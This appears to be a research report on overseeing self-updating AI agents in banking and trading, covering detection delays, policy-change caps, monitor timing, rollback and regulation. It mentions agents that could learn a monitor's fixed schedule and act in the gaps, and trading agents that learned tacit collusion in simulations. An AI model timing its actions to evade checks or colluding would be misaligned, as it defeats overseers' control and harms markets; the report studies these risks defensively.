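Quantitative funds had a similar experience in August 2007. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise Khandani and Lo (2007), who describe how the managers of one or more large share portfolios had to sell assets to reduce their debts. The sales moved prices and caused losses at many other funds, which had no formal connection to the sellers but had built similar portfolios. A list of a fund's lenders and trading partners would therefore not have shown where its losses might come from.

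In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading strategies interacted while the market was under stress. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that intermediaries did not change their behaviour as prices fell. A monitor that looks for changes in an agent's behaviour can miss this kind of risk, because an agent can follow its approved policy throughout and still contribute to a crash through the way that policy interacts with other agents' policies.

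Learning agents may also come to coordinate. In simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025), which Aldridge and Krawciw also describe, traders that used reinforcement learning earned more than they would have in a competitive market, without any agreement or communication. They responded too weakly to their private information, so prices became less informative and the market less liquid. A firm that checked only its own agent's profits would probably have considered the results good.

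Dou and colleagues (2026) later found that such agents could either stabilise prices or learn to profit together from a bubble, depending on the market. These results are theoretical and simulated, so they don't show how common such coordination is in real markets. But they suggest that a monitor should look for unusually weak reactions as well as unusually strong ones. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore recommend that firms worried about collusion set alarms for regret in both directions.

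Agents can also fail together because they rely on the same language model. Suppose each agent in a large group has a 1% chance of failing in any month, and each failure costs $1 million. The expected monthly loss is $10,000 per agent whether they fail separately or together, but the worst months are much worse if they fail together. If failures are independent, the 95% expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of months, approaches $10,000 per agent as the group grows. If one shared flaw causes every failure, all the agents fail in 1% of months, and the expected shortfall is $200,000 per agent, however many agents there are.

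Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result: when agents share a model, expected shortfall can't fall below a certain level, however many agents are added. They also consider agents that respond to each other, in which case total harm depends on a fixed point, as in the lender example, and can't be found by adding up each agent's separate harm. Both authors work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They describe their paper as preliminary and say that calibrating the model to real data remains an open problem.

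Aldridge and Krawciw try to illustrate crowding with two simulated trading agents, whose returns depend partly on a shared signal. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress. These figures sound like findings, but they are targets to which the researchers fitted the model. They also chose each agent's own chance of losing money:

| | Calm | Stress |
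|---|---|---|
| Chance that each agent loses money | 60% | 85% |
| Correlation between their returns | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Chance that both lose money if they are independent | 36% | 72% |
| Chance that both lose money in the model | 39.2% | 79.3% |

The chance of a joint drawdown rises by about 40 percentage points under stress, but it would rise by 36 points even if the agents were independent, because each is then more likely to lose money. Crowding therefore accounts for little of the increase. The model also counts any negative return as a drawdown, so it doesn't show whether the losses would be large.

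Crowding matters more for rare, large losses. If two firms each run an agent with a 5% chance of a large loss, the chance that both suffer one is 0.25% when the agents are independent and 5% when they always move together. Each firm's own loss distribution is the same in both cases, and so are its value at risk and expected shortfall. But a bank that had lent to both firms would be twenty times as likely to see both suffer large losses at once if the agents always moved together.

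Some evidence from real prices is consistent with crowding but doesn't establish it. Didisheim and colleagues (2026), whose work Aldridge and Krawciw discuss, tested a strategy that uses language models to trade on news. They measured its Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility, over rolling five-year periods. The ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018, as similar language models became widely available. Other investors were probably using the same information, which would reduce the strategy's profits. The decline doesn't show whether those investors' agents would all sell at once in a crisis.

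A firm can't see this overlap in its own logs. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms tell supervisors which data feeds and outside models their agents depend on. Supervisors could then identify shared inputs, but they would also need trading records to find agents that have learned to coordinate. In the meantime, a firm can run stress tests that assume other firms hold the same positions and sell at the same time. In the example with ten firms, each would plan for a fall of 4% instead of 2.1%, though in practice a firm would have to guess how many others held the same positions.

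## How fast should an agent be allowed to change its own policy?

Even a bank that knows how much an agent could lose needs time to find out that the losses have begun. Suppose a credit agent makes 50 loans a day, of which 2% normally go bad, and an update raises that share to 3%. The bank doesn't learn how a loan has turned out until 90 days later. If it uses a one-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it needs about 1,400 outcomes:

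n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.02)]² ≈ 1,400

The agent takes 28 days to make that many loans, and the last of them take another 90 days to mature, so the bank waits 118 days. An agent that retrains every week will have updated about 17 times by then. If the rate stays at 3%, it will have made about 59 more bad loans than at the old rate.

More data would shorten the wait only a little. With 500 loans a day, the bank would still wait 93 days. Even if the share of bad loans tripled to 6%, which takes only about 116 outcomes to detect, the bank would wait 92 days. Refreshing the dashboard every hour would make no difference, because the delay comes from how long loans take to show an outcome.

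Weekly updates also make the result hard to interpret. The 1,400 loans come from four versions of the agent, all of which the bank replaced about three months before the test. A rate of 3% could mean that all four versions were slightly worse than before, or that three were fine and one had a rate of 6%. The bank would have to use a single version for four weeks to judge it on 1,400 loans.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the bank knows the normal rate is exactly 2%. If it compares the live agent with a frozen version instead, it needs about 3,000 outcomes from each. With 50 loans a day split between the two, it would wait about 210 days, long enough for about 30 updates.

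### Three limits

A company can limit how quickly an agent acts, how much its policy changes in one update, or how much the policy has changed in total since somebody last approved it.

| Limit | Example for the credit agent | What it helps to prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute or hour | At most ten loans an hour | A fault that does great damage before anyone can react | A bad policy that the agent carries out slowly |
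| Policy change per update | Each version must decide almost as the last one did | A sudden change in behaviour | Many small changes in the same direction |
| Total change since the last approval | No version may differ from the approved one in more than a fifth of decisions | Gradual drift away from what people reviewed | Faults in the approved version, and changes in the world |

A limit on actions is the easiest to enforce, because ordinary software can count loans. The other two limits require a *policy distance*, a measure of how differently two policies act in the same situations.

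### Policy distance and trust regions

One common policy distance is *total variation*. If two versions of an agent choose action i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the total variation between them is

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose the old version gives a certain kind of applicant a low credit limit 70% of the time, a medium one 20% and a high one 10%, and the new version does so 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The total variation is 0.1, so the bank could pair up the two versions' random choices so that they agree on nine such applicants in ten.

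Another measure is the KL divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is about 0.039 here. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses a result called Pinsker's inequality to connect the two:

D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2)

An engineer who caps the KL divergence therefore caps the total variation too.

Researchers developed limits of this kind to make training more reliable. An engineer has to use data collected by the old policy to estimate how well a new one will do, and the estimate gets less accurate as the two policies differ more. Kakade and Langford (2002) studied an agent that follows a new policy with probability a and otherwise follows the old one. The expected gain is proportional to a, while the possible error in the estimate is proportional to a². So if the new policy looks better at all, a small enough value of a guarantees an improvement.

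Schulman and colleagues extended this result in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) to policies that are not mixtures. They replaced *a* with the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. Their practical method looks for the best new policy within a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimate to be reliable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that limiting the policy update also limits how much the states the agent visits can change.

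That second effect weakens quickly when an agent takes many steps. If two policies differ by 0.07 in every state, they can agree on ten successive actions with a probability of only 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. So more than half the time, the new policy could reach a situation that the old one would not have.

Engineers still use trust regions to train language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same limit in its total-variation and KL forms. How much change the limit allows depends on whether engineers count a whole reply as one action or count each token, the short pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. An average of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, which allows a total variation of up to 0.5 between the two versions' replies.

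The guarantee also assumes that the environment responds to each action as it did before. It allows for a new policy that phones more customers, but not for customers who stop answering because of the extra calls. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) bounds the loss from this kind of change separately. When the transition probabilities in use differ from those in training, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps in a task, so doubling the steps could quadruple the loss. The paper's experiments used two simple games, and the agent did not cause the shifts. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a trust region as a safety guarantee for an agent whose environment reacts to it.

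### Small but harmful changes

A policy can stay within a cap and still become dangerous, partly because of how engineers compute the distance between the old and new policies. The original guarantee limits the largest difference in any state. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that it is not clear how to calculate that maximum, so the practical method uses an average over the states that the old policy visits.

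An average can hide a drastic change for a few people. Suppose an agent used to reject 5% of applicants who had recently been in hospital and now rejects 95% of them. If these people make up less than about 0.4% of applicants and nobody else's treatment has changed, the average KL divergence stays under 0.01. A bank can reduce this risk by computing the divergence and setting a limit for each group separately, but it has to think of the groups in advance.

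Policy distance doesn't measure harm either. If an agent starts sending every reminder at ten o'clock instead of nine, the total variation distance between its old and new policies is 1, the maximum, but probably nobody minds. If a trading agent makes 1% of its trades fifty times larger, the distance is only 0.01. A cap on policy change therefore can't replace a risk metric or a firm limit on trade size. It is better suited to catching changes that nobody thought to forbid.

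### How small steps add up

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the trust-region guarantee as one of improvement "at each update". This guarantee does not limit how far a series of updates can move an agent. A KL cap of 0.01 limits total variation to about 0.07 per update, and the total variation after several updates is at most the sum of these limits. After 15 updates, the sum is 1.06. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the sum no longer limits how far the agent could have moved. The bank with weekly updates passed this point before it detected the rise in bad loans, which took about 17 updates.

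An agent can move a long way under such a cap without doing anything strange. Suppose a collections agent phones 10% of late customers and texts the rest, and each weekly update shifts it as far towards phoning as a KL cap of 0.01 allows.

| Weekly updates | Share of late customers the agent phones | Total variation from the approved version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.37 |
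| 9 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 13 | 90% | 0.80 |

No single update exceeds the cap, but the KL divergence between the approved version and the last one is about 1.75, or 175 times what the cap allows in one step. Thirteen weeks is 91 days, so if outcomes take 90 days to mature, the bank is only beginning to see the results of the first week.

Real updates may partly cancel out, in which case the agent's policy will change less overall. But feedback can easily push updates in a consistent direction, for example when each round of calls creates records that make calling look better.

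A limit on total change would stop this agent much earlier. If no version may differ from the approved one by more than 0.2, the agent can't phone more than 30% of late customers, and its fourth update fails the check. To guarantee the same limit over 17 updates using only a cap on each update, the bank would need a KL cap of about 0.0003, which is about 36 times stricter and might prevent useful learning. A looser cap on each update combined with a firm limit on the total seems more practical.

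The approved version has to stay fixed until a person reviews the agent again. If software replaces the approved version after each successful update, the limit on total change becomes a limit on single updates.

Malenfant adds up policy movements in a similar way for agents that learn alongside each other. The aim is to work out how long a pattern in one agent's successes, such as finding the key before reaching the door, will last while the other agents keep learning. The pattern's guaranteed lifetime is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles the lifetime. In a small corridor problem with an exact solution, the measured lifetimes followed this rule almost perfectly.

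So slower learning makes the pattern last longer, but not forever. Malenfant also found, in two larger studies, that the erosion of such patterns predicted failures well enough for people to intervene in time. If this holds for other agents, a company could schedule reviews based on how much the agent has changed, as well as at fixed intervals.

### What slowing down does to a feedback loop

The lender that predicts its average loss per loan shows what smaller steps can and can't do. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real lender. If the lender predicts p, its average loss is 10 + e × p. Full retraining replaces p with the loss the lender has just observed, but a cautious lender moves only a fraction a of the way there:

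new p = (1 − a) × p + a × (10 + e × p)

The prediction that comes true is p* = 10 / (1 − e). Subtracting p* from both sides gives the distance that remains after an update:

new p − p* = [1 − a(1 − e)] × (p − p*)

Each update therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − a(1 − e). The loop settles if this multiplier is between −1 and 1.

| e | Multiplier with full retraining (a = 1) | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
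|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |

When e is −1.5, the lender's help for risky borrowers is so effective that full retraining overshoots by more each time. The predictions go 0, 10, −5, 17.5. With half steps, they go 0, 5, 3.75, 4.06, and settle at 4. They would also settle there with any other step below 0.8 of a full one.

When e is 1.2, the multiplier is above 1 for every positive a. Higher predictions cause losses that are higher still, so smaller steps still move the predictions in the wrong direction, but more slowly. With full retraining, the distance doubles about every 4 updates. With a at 0.1, doubling takes 35 updates. Over the 17 updates that the bank needed to detect its problem, the distance grows 22-fold with full retraining but only 1.4-fold with the smaller steps. A bank that can't tell in advance whether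 its loop will run away has a good reason to start with small steps.

Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining in small enough steps succeeds under the same limit on sensitivity as full retraining. With squared error and no external drift, the lender moves a fifth of the way under their formula when e is 0.5, but less than 3% of the way when e is 0.9. Their theorem doesn't cover the case where e is −1.5, in which half steps succeed although full retraining fails. Sensitivity ignores the direction of the response, so any limit that allowed −1.5 would also allow 1.5, where no step size works.

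Retraining less often also slows change, but it leaves the multiplier unchanged. A lender with e at −1.5 that fully retrains every quarter will still overshoot, only over several years. When e is 1.2, full retraining every ten weeks doubles the distance in about 38 weeks, roughly as long as weekly steps of one tenth would take. Less frequent retraining does give the bank enough time to judge each version.

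An agent that changes its policy slowly also responds slowly when the world changes for reasons other than its own actions. Suppose e is 0.5 and a worsening economy adds 10 cents a week to the average loss. A lender that fully retrains every week eventually underestimates its losses by 20 cents per loan. One that moves only a tenth of the way to the retrained prediction each week underestimates them by $2. Even when nothing outside changes, the slower lender needs 90 updates, instead of 7, to close 99% of the gap between its first prediction and the right one.

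Lee and Zrnic's results suggest a similar drawback. They analyse a method that updates after every record, in ever smaller steps. Their guarantee for it is useful only if outside changes die away fairly fast. They have a better guarantee for a method that collects more records between deployments, but they don't know whether the difference is real or comes from their proof.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't require the bank to let the agent change freely. If the live agent and a frozen version both start losing more money, the cause is probably external, and the bank can approve a larger step. In the meantime, staff can lower the maximum loan without waiting for the agent to learn. If only the live agent is getting worse, the bank probably shouldn't let it learn faster.

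### How often must a monitor look?

Some problems appear much sooner than a bad loan. A trading firm can see an agent's positions immediately, so its delay depends mainly on how often the monitor checks them. Nagaraj and Lee analyse an agent that begins at a safe distance from some limit, such as a cap on borrowing. It then enters a faulty mode that carries it towards the limit at a steady speed. The expected time before the monitor detects this is

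delay = Δ × (½ + ln(1/r) / K)

Here Δ is the time between checks, r is the tolerated false-alarm level, and K is how much information each check gives about whether the agent is faulty. The delay plus the time needed to react must be shorter than the time the agent takes to reach the limit. Nagaraj and Lee call this the Nyquist condition, after the signal-processing rule for how often one must sample a signal to reconstruct it.

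In the trading example, the agent would reach its limit in 20 seconds. With K at 0.2 and a false-alarm level of one in a thousand, the monitor needs about 35 checks.

| Time between checks | Time to detect and react | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.55 seconds | Yes |
| 1 second | 35 seconds | No |
| 30 seconds | About 17.5 minutes | No |

The longest acceptable interval between checks is a little under 0.6 seconds. Limiting the agent's actions would allow a longer one. If the agent could trade only half as fast, it would take 40 seconds to reach its limit, and one check a second would be just enough. A company should therefore choose its action limit and monitoring frequency together. It should also leave a wide margin, because these numbers are illustrative and the delays in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation differed from the formula by about 14%.

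A control on actions can also hide the evidence that a monitor needs. If a throttle blocks most of a faulty agent's orders, its positions look normal, and a monitor that reads only positions may miss the fault. Nagaraj and Lee address this by recording what the agent attempts before any control blocks it. The credit agent's log should likewise include the loans that a limit prevented.

Using several monitors helps less if they share a weakness. Five monitors that read the same log will all miss whatever the log leaves out. The timing of their checks also matters. If ten monitors each check once a minute at the same moment, the agent goes unobserved for 60 seconds at a time. If they take turns, the gap is only 6 seconds. An agent might learn a fixed schedule and act in the gaps, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend adding a small random shift to the turns, which keeps the longest gap under 12 seconds.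 Taking turns doesn't make detection faster on average, because the total number of checks stays the same.

### Actions that nobody can undo

No monitor is fast enough for an action that is complete as soon as it begins, such as executing a trade. Nagaraj and Lee model such events as arriving at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of at least one in a period T is then

1 − e^(−λT)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If an irreversible disaster happens once every 1,000 days on average, the chance of one within a year is 31%, whatever the number of monitors or the frequency of their checks. The only way to reduce it is to lower λ by taking the dangerous action out of the agent's reach. A trading firm can refuse oversized orders before they reach the market, and a software company can remove an agent's permission to change its live database.

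This conclusion follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's stated assumption that nothing a monitor does while the agent is running can affect λ. Their simulation makes the same assumption, so it isn't independent evidence. The assumption fits a single catastrophe better than a series of smaller ones. If a payments agent sends money to the wrong account, stopping the agent won't recover the money, but it will prevent the next wrong payment.

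A company can also give itself time to react by delaying the final step. If a payment doesn't become final for ten minutes, a monitor that needs four minutes can cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention, because the company has to build them in beforehand. Delays are less useful for credit, since borrowers won't wait 90 days while the bank finds out whether similar loans went bad.

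### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a new version handles some of the cases before it handles the rest. Suppose again that 3% of the new version's loans are bad instead of 2%, and that the bank needs 1,400 outcomes to notice.

| How the bank releases the new version | Days until detection | Extra bad loans by then |
|---|---|---|
| To all applicants | 118 | 59 |
| To half of them | 146 | 37 |
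| To a tenth of them | 370 | 19 |
| To all applicants for 28 days, then back to the old version while the loans mature | 118 | 14 |

A small stage limits the harm but takes over a year to test the new version. In this example, releasing the version fully for four weeks and then waiting is faster and does less harm, because the new version makes no more loans than the test requires. The bank could then update only about three times a year instead of every week. It would also be exposed for those four weeks to any fault much worse than a one-point rise, so it might begin with a few days at a tenth of full release.

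Small stages also tend to understate self-induced drift. In the earlier trading example, the agent barely affected prices when it held $10 million but doubled their fall when it held $100 million. Similarly, customers may start ignoring calls from an unfamiliar number only after the bank has phoned most of them. Good results with a tenth of customers therefore don't establish how the rest will respond, so the bank should keep watching for new effects at every stage.

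### Pauses and rollback

When a monitor raises an alarm, the company can pause the agent's learning or its actions. Pausing learning leaves the current policy running, so it doesn't help if that policy is the problem, and losses may keep growing. In the earlier lender example, the average loss was $10, plus 0.6 times the previous loss, plus 0.6 times the lender's prediction. If the lender stops retraining when its prediction is $10 and its average loss is $22, the loss still climbs to $29, then $34, and levels off at $40.

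Pausing the agent's actions stops it from doing new harm, but the bank still has to decide on loans. The bank should choose a fallback in advance, such as a simple rule or a team of loan officers, and check that it can handle the work. Records from the pause reflect the fallback's decisions, so engineers shouldn't use them to judge the agent.

*Rollback*, which means restoring an earlier version, is a sensible first response to a bad update and works well if the company notices the problem quickly. But restoring the old weights doesn't undo the effects the update has already had on the world. Suppose the same lender starts with a prediction of 0 and an average loss of $10. After three retrainings, its average loss is about $54. If it then goes back to predicting 0, the next average loss is $42, because much of the previous loss carries over. The loss then falls gradually towards $25, where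 it would have settled if the lender had predicted 0 all along. An engineer who expected the loss to return to $10 might decide that the rollback had failed and make another change too soon.

After a rollback at a real bank, borrowers would still have the debts they took on under the newer version, and good customers who left because of a low limit wouldn't automatically return. The old version may also be wrong for new reasons if the economy has changed since the bank approved it. A rollback is therefore a new deployment of an old policy, and it needs fresh monitoring and a new baseline.

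An agent with a memory has at least two things to restore, its policy and the memory itself. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, propose an architecture that keeps the agent's adjustable policy separate from its stored memory. Each has its own record of changes and its own rollback, so undoing a change to one leaves the other as it was. This makes it easier to tell which one altered the agent's behaviour. However, if an operator restores only the policy, the agent may still use notes that a faulty version wrote. The operator has to check that the policy and memory versions are compatible before using them together. Zou and Donz tested some components in controlled settings but say they have not yet shown any benefit from the complete system.

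Staff must also find and correct any misleading notes that the faulty version left in customers' files, or the restored version will act on them too. Staff can do this only if the log records which version wrote each note.

### When behaviour changes without an update

A cap on each update works only if there are updates to check. If a language-model agent's behaviour shifts because of its memory or instructions while its weights stay the same, a rule that compares only weights would measure no change.

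The bank can instead do dry runs of the approved and current versions, each with its own memory and instructions, on a set of test cases and compare how often they choose each action. Since memory can change after every task, the limits should apply both to the change in each week and to the total change since approval. An operator who rewrites the agent's instructions should run the same check before using the new ones.

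The measurement needs many runs because language models choose partly at random. Suppose two identical versions each choose between two actions with equal probability. If the bank runs each version 100 times on one case, chance alone will produce an apparent distance of about 0.06 on average. That is nearly as large as the 0.07 movement that a KL cap of 0.01 allows. With 10,000 runs each, the apparent distance drops to about 0.006, but the cost may be too high for a large set of cases. A bank could use more runs for decisions that could do serious harm and fewer for the rest.

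Test cases can also become outdated. An agent that behaves as before on last year's applications may behave differently on the ones it gets now, especially if its own decisions have changed who applies. The bank should add recent cases and keep the old ones so that it can still measure the total change.

The bank can also limit the memory directly. It could hold new entries in a separate store until someone has checked a sample or the agent has passed the test cases with them included. This also slows useful learning, and a sample may miss the one harmful note. For an agent that sends reminders, the bank might reasonably accept that risk and clear the memory at each review. The bank has a stronger case for keeping the memory fixed between approvals if the agent sets credit limits.

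## What do regulators require of systems that change themselves or their data?

US federal bank regulators have issued no binding rule on how far a credit agent may change, so a bank that keeps its agent's memory fixed between approvals does so by choice. To deal with the problems described above, a rule would have to recognise self-induced drift, tie decisions to outcomes or risk, and limit how much a system may change between reviews. Existing rules do some of this. The firmest limits apply to medical devices and trading, and the clearest mention of feedback is in an EU law whose duties for lenders don't apply until December 2027.

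### US guidance on bank models

For fifteen years, US banks managed their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced it with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. In it, the agencies advise banks to check whether a model still performs as expected when products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions change.

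The list doesn't mention changes that the model causes. An examiner could read "clients" broadly enough to include customers who left because of a low credit limit, but a bank that followed the passage literally would probably look for causes outside the model. SR 11-7 had a very similar list, so the gap isn't new.

The agencies advise banks to compare a model's outputs with what happened, and to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model if the two persistently differ. This works badly when decisions based on the model affect the outcomes. The bank whose credit cuts made its overestimate come true would find no difference. The hospital whose appointments halved readmissions would find a large one and might recalibrate a model that was right.

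The new guidance, SR 26-2, also sets no interval between reviews, while SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The loss is small for the agents discussed here, because one that retrains every week could change 52 times between annual reviews.

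The agencies that issued SR 26-2 expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose controls for these systems under their general risk management. The agencies don't define "agentic", so it is hard to tell exactly what the footnote excludes. Suppose a credit agent contains a statistical model that estimates risk, a fixed rule that turns the estimate into a credit limit, and a language model that handles the application. The statistical model is probably in scope. The rule isn't, because the guidance excludes deterministic rules from its definition of a model,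 and the footnote excludes the language model.

In GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international consultation on AI in finance, Malka Sprung argues that supervisors should assess each component by what it does rather than by the label on the whole system. That would determine which rules apply to each part, but feedback passes through all the parts. A bank that validated only the statistical model would leave out the step that changes the data.

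When the agencies released SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) announced that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would create no rules, but researchers and banks could use it to raise self-induced drift with the agencies. The agencies had not yet issued it when Sprung wrote in July, and there is no sign that they have since. The FDIC has published a separate request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* says it concerns IT examinations, with questions about matters such as ransomware and how to tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

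### What US examiners look for

On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. The bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the federal government's new name for AI in its title. The framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications can change what it does after approval. These are all changes to the agent, so a bank could track every one of them and still not know whether its customers had changed in response.

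The OCC ties the strength of controls to how much harm an AI system could do. Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four risk tiers, depending on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much the system does without a person. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The tiers describe possible harm, not how much of last year's losses an agent caused.

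The framework also contains several of the limits on action described earlier. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallback processes among the controls for agents. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank may also describe in testable terms what a system is allowed to do, before deployment and again after a material change. Examiners may treat anything outside that description as a control failure, even if the action looks reasonable.

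A bank could write, for example, that its agent may not cut a credit limit by more than 20% without a loan officer's approval. This rule would stop sudden deep cuts, but the agent could still make a permitted cut every quarter until customers started missing payments, unless the bank also limited the total reduction.

Banks may take the framework more seriously than its legal status suggests, because examiners were already asking similar questions. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about kill switches and their use of AI in lending. The Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October the three agencies were asking what limits banks put on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions,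 whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, examiners are collecting much of the information a bank would need to trace a loss to a decision, but they may not be collecting the probabilities it would need to estimate the outcome of a different decision.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and unlike the US guidance, it refers to feedback loops by name. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 15(4), the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The provider must also address any such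 feedback loop with appropriate mitigation measures.

This describes the policing example well but fits other kinds of self-induced drift less well. A credit agent whose weights stay fixed between quarterly retrainings may not count as a system that continues to learn, even though its decisions alter its data every day. It is also unclear whether an agent that only saves notes in memory is learning in this sense. And the readmission model's outputs weren't biased, although they made later records misleading.

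Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, on its interaction with other AI systems. That interaction could include one agent's notes reaching another agent. But the article doesn't specify how to measure performance when a system's decisions affect outcomes, so a provider could probably comply with ordinary accuracy figures. If a software company provides the system to a bank, the bank rather than the provider has most of the repayment records.

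Article 43(4) of the Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This exemption covers changes to both the system and its performance, so the provider has to state how much each may change.

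How strict this is depends on how the provider describes the planned changes. A plan that permitted weekly retraining "on recent data" might cover a long series of small updates in one direction, but it would cover far fewer if it also capped how far the system could move from the assessed version. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outside body wouldn't necessarily check whether the plan included such a cap.

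These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to GOLDAi, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer of a medical device to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. FDA guidance recommends that a plan for an AI device describe each intended modification, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that goes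 beyond its authorised plan may need a new review.

This is stronger than a general duty to monitor, because the maker has to set the tests before seeing the new version. It still leaves open where the test data come from. Suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm may retrain it once a year if the new version catches at least 90% of cases in recent hospital records. If successful treatment has made some correct warnings look false, as in the earlier example, a new version would score better by ignoring those patients' symptoms.

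A plan could avoid this by requiring that some test cases come from a holdout group or from hospitals that don't use the alarm, and the FDA's format for plans allows this requirement. But a maker who didn't suspect the problem could write a careful plan, follow it exactly and still release a worse alarm every year.

### Trading rules that work without finding the cause

Regulators have put the strictest limits on trading systems. In the EU, the regulation RTS 6 has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since 2018. Their systems must check orders against limits on price, value and volume before sending them. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a staff member turns it back on. Firms also need a kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and real-time monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. In the earlier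 example, where a faulty agent reached its limit in 20 seconds, such an alert would leave 15 seconds to react.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. US exchanges halt trading across the market, usually for 15 minutes, when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. Regulators tightened the rules for these halts after the flash crash of 2010.

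A halt of this kind deals with self-induced effects without anyone having to measure them. Suppose trading agents together double any fall that outside news causes. News that would have lowered prices by 3.5% then lowers them by 7% and triggers the halt. The exchange doesn't need to know how much of the fall the agents caused, or even that they were involved. The pause stops each sale from triggering the next and gives people time to decide whether to buy.

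RTS 6 goes a little further towards recognising feedback. Firms have to test that an algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working under stress, which requires some thought about its effect on the market. They must also validate their systems every year, and a person chosen by senior management has to review any material change. That last rule suits new versions proposed by an engineer, but it is harder to apply to an agent that changes itself slightly after every trade, because each change may be too small to count as material.

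Lending has no close equivalent of these controls. A regulator could cap the number of loans an agent makes in an hour, but the resulting defaults would still take months to appear, and a bank can't cancel a loan it has paid out the way it can cancel an unexecuted order.

### Agents in other supervisors' texts

Australia has rules specifically for agents, but they apply to government agencies, not banks. Under an addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, agencies must continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. The addendum suggests checks such as whether the agent still pursues its set goals, how agents affect each other, and whether their memory contains stale or poisoned entries. These checks might have caught the note that described a customer in hospital as unwilling to engage.

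However, the addendum's examples of a changing environment are constraints and authorisations, not people. Suppose a benefits agency used an agent whose stern letters discouraged some eligible people from applying. Staff could carry out every suggested check without noticing this, because the agent would be following its rules and the missing applicants would generate no errors. The standard also recommends a "control tower" to oversee all agents, whose role may include making sure that each one uses the best model available. Replacing an agent's model would change its policy, so an agency that did this often would have trouble knowing which version had caused which effects.

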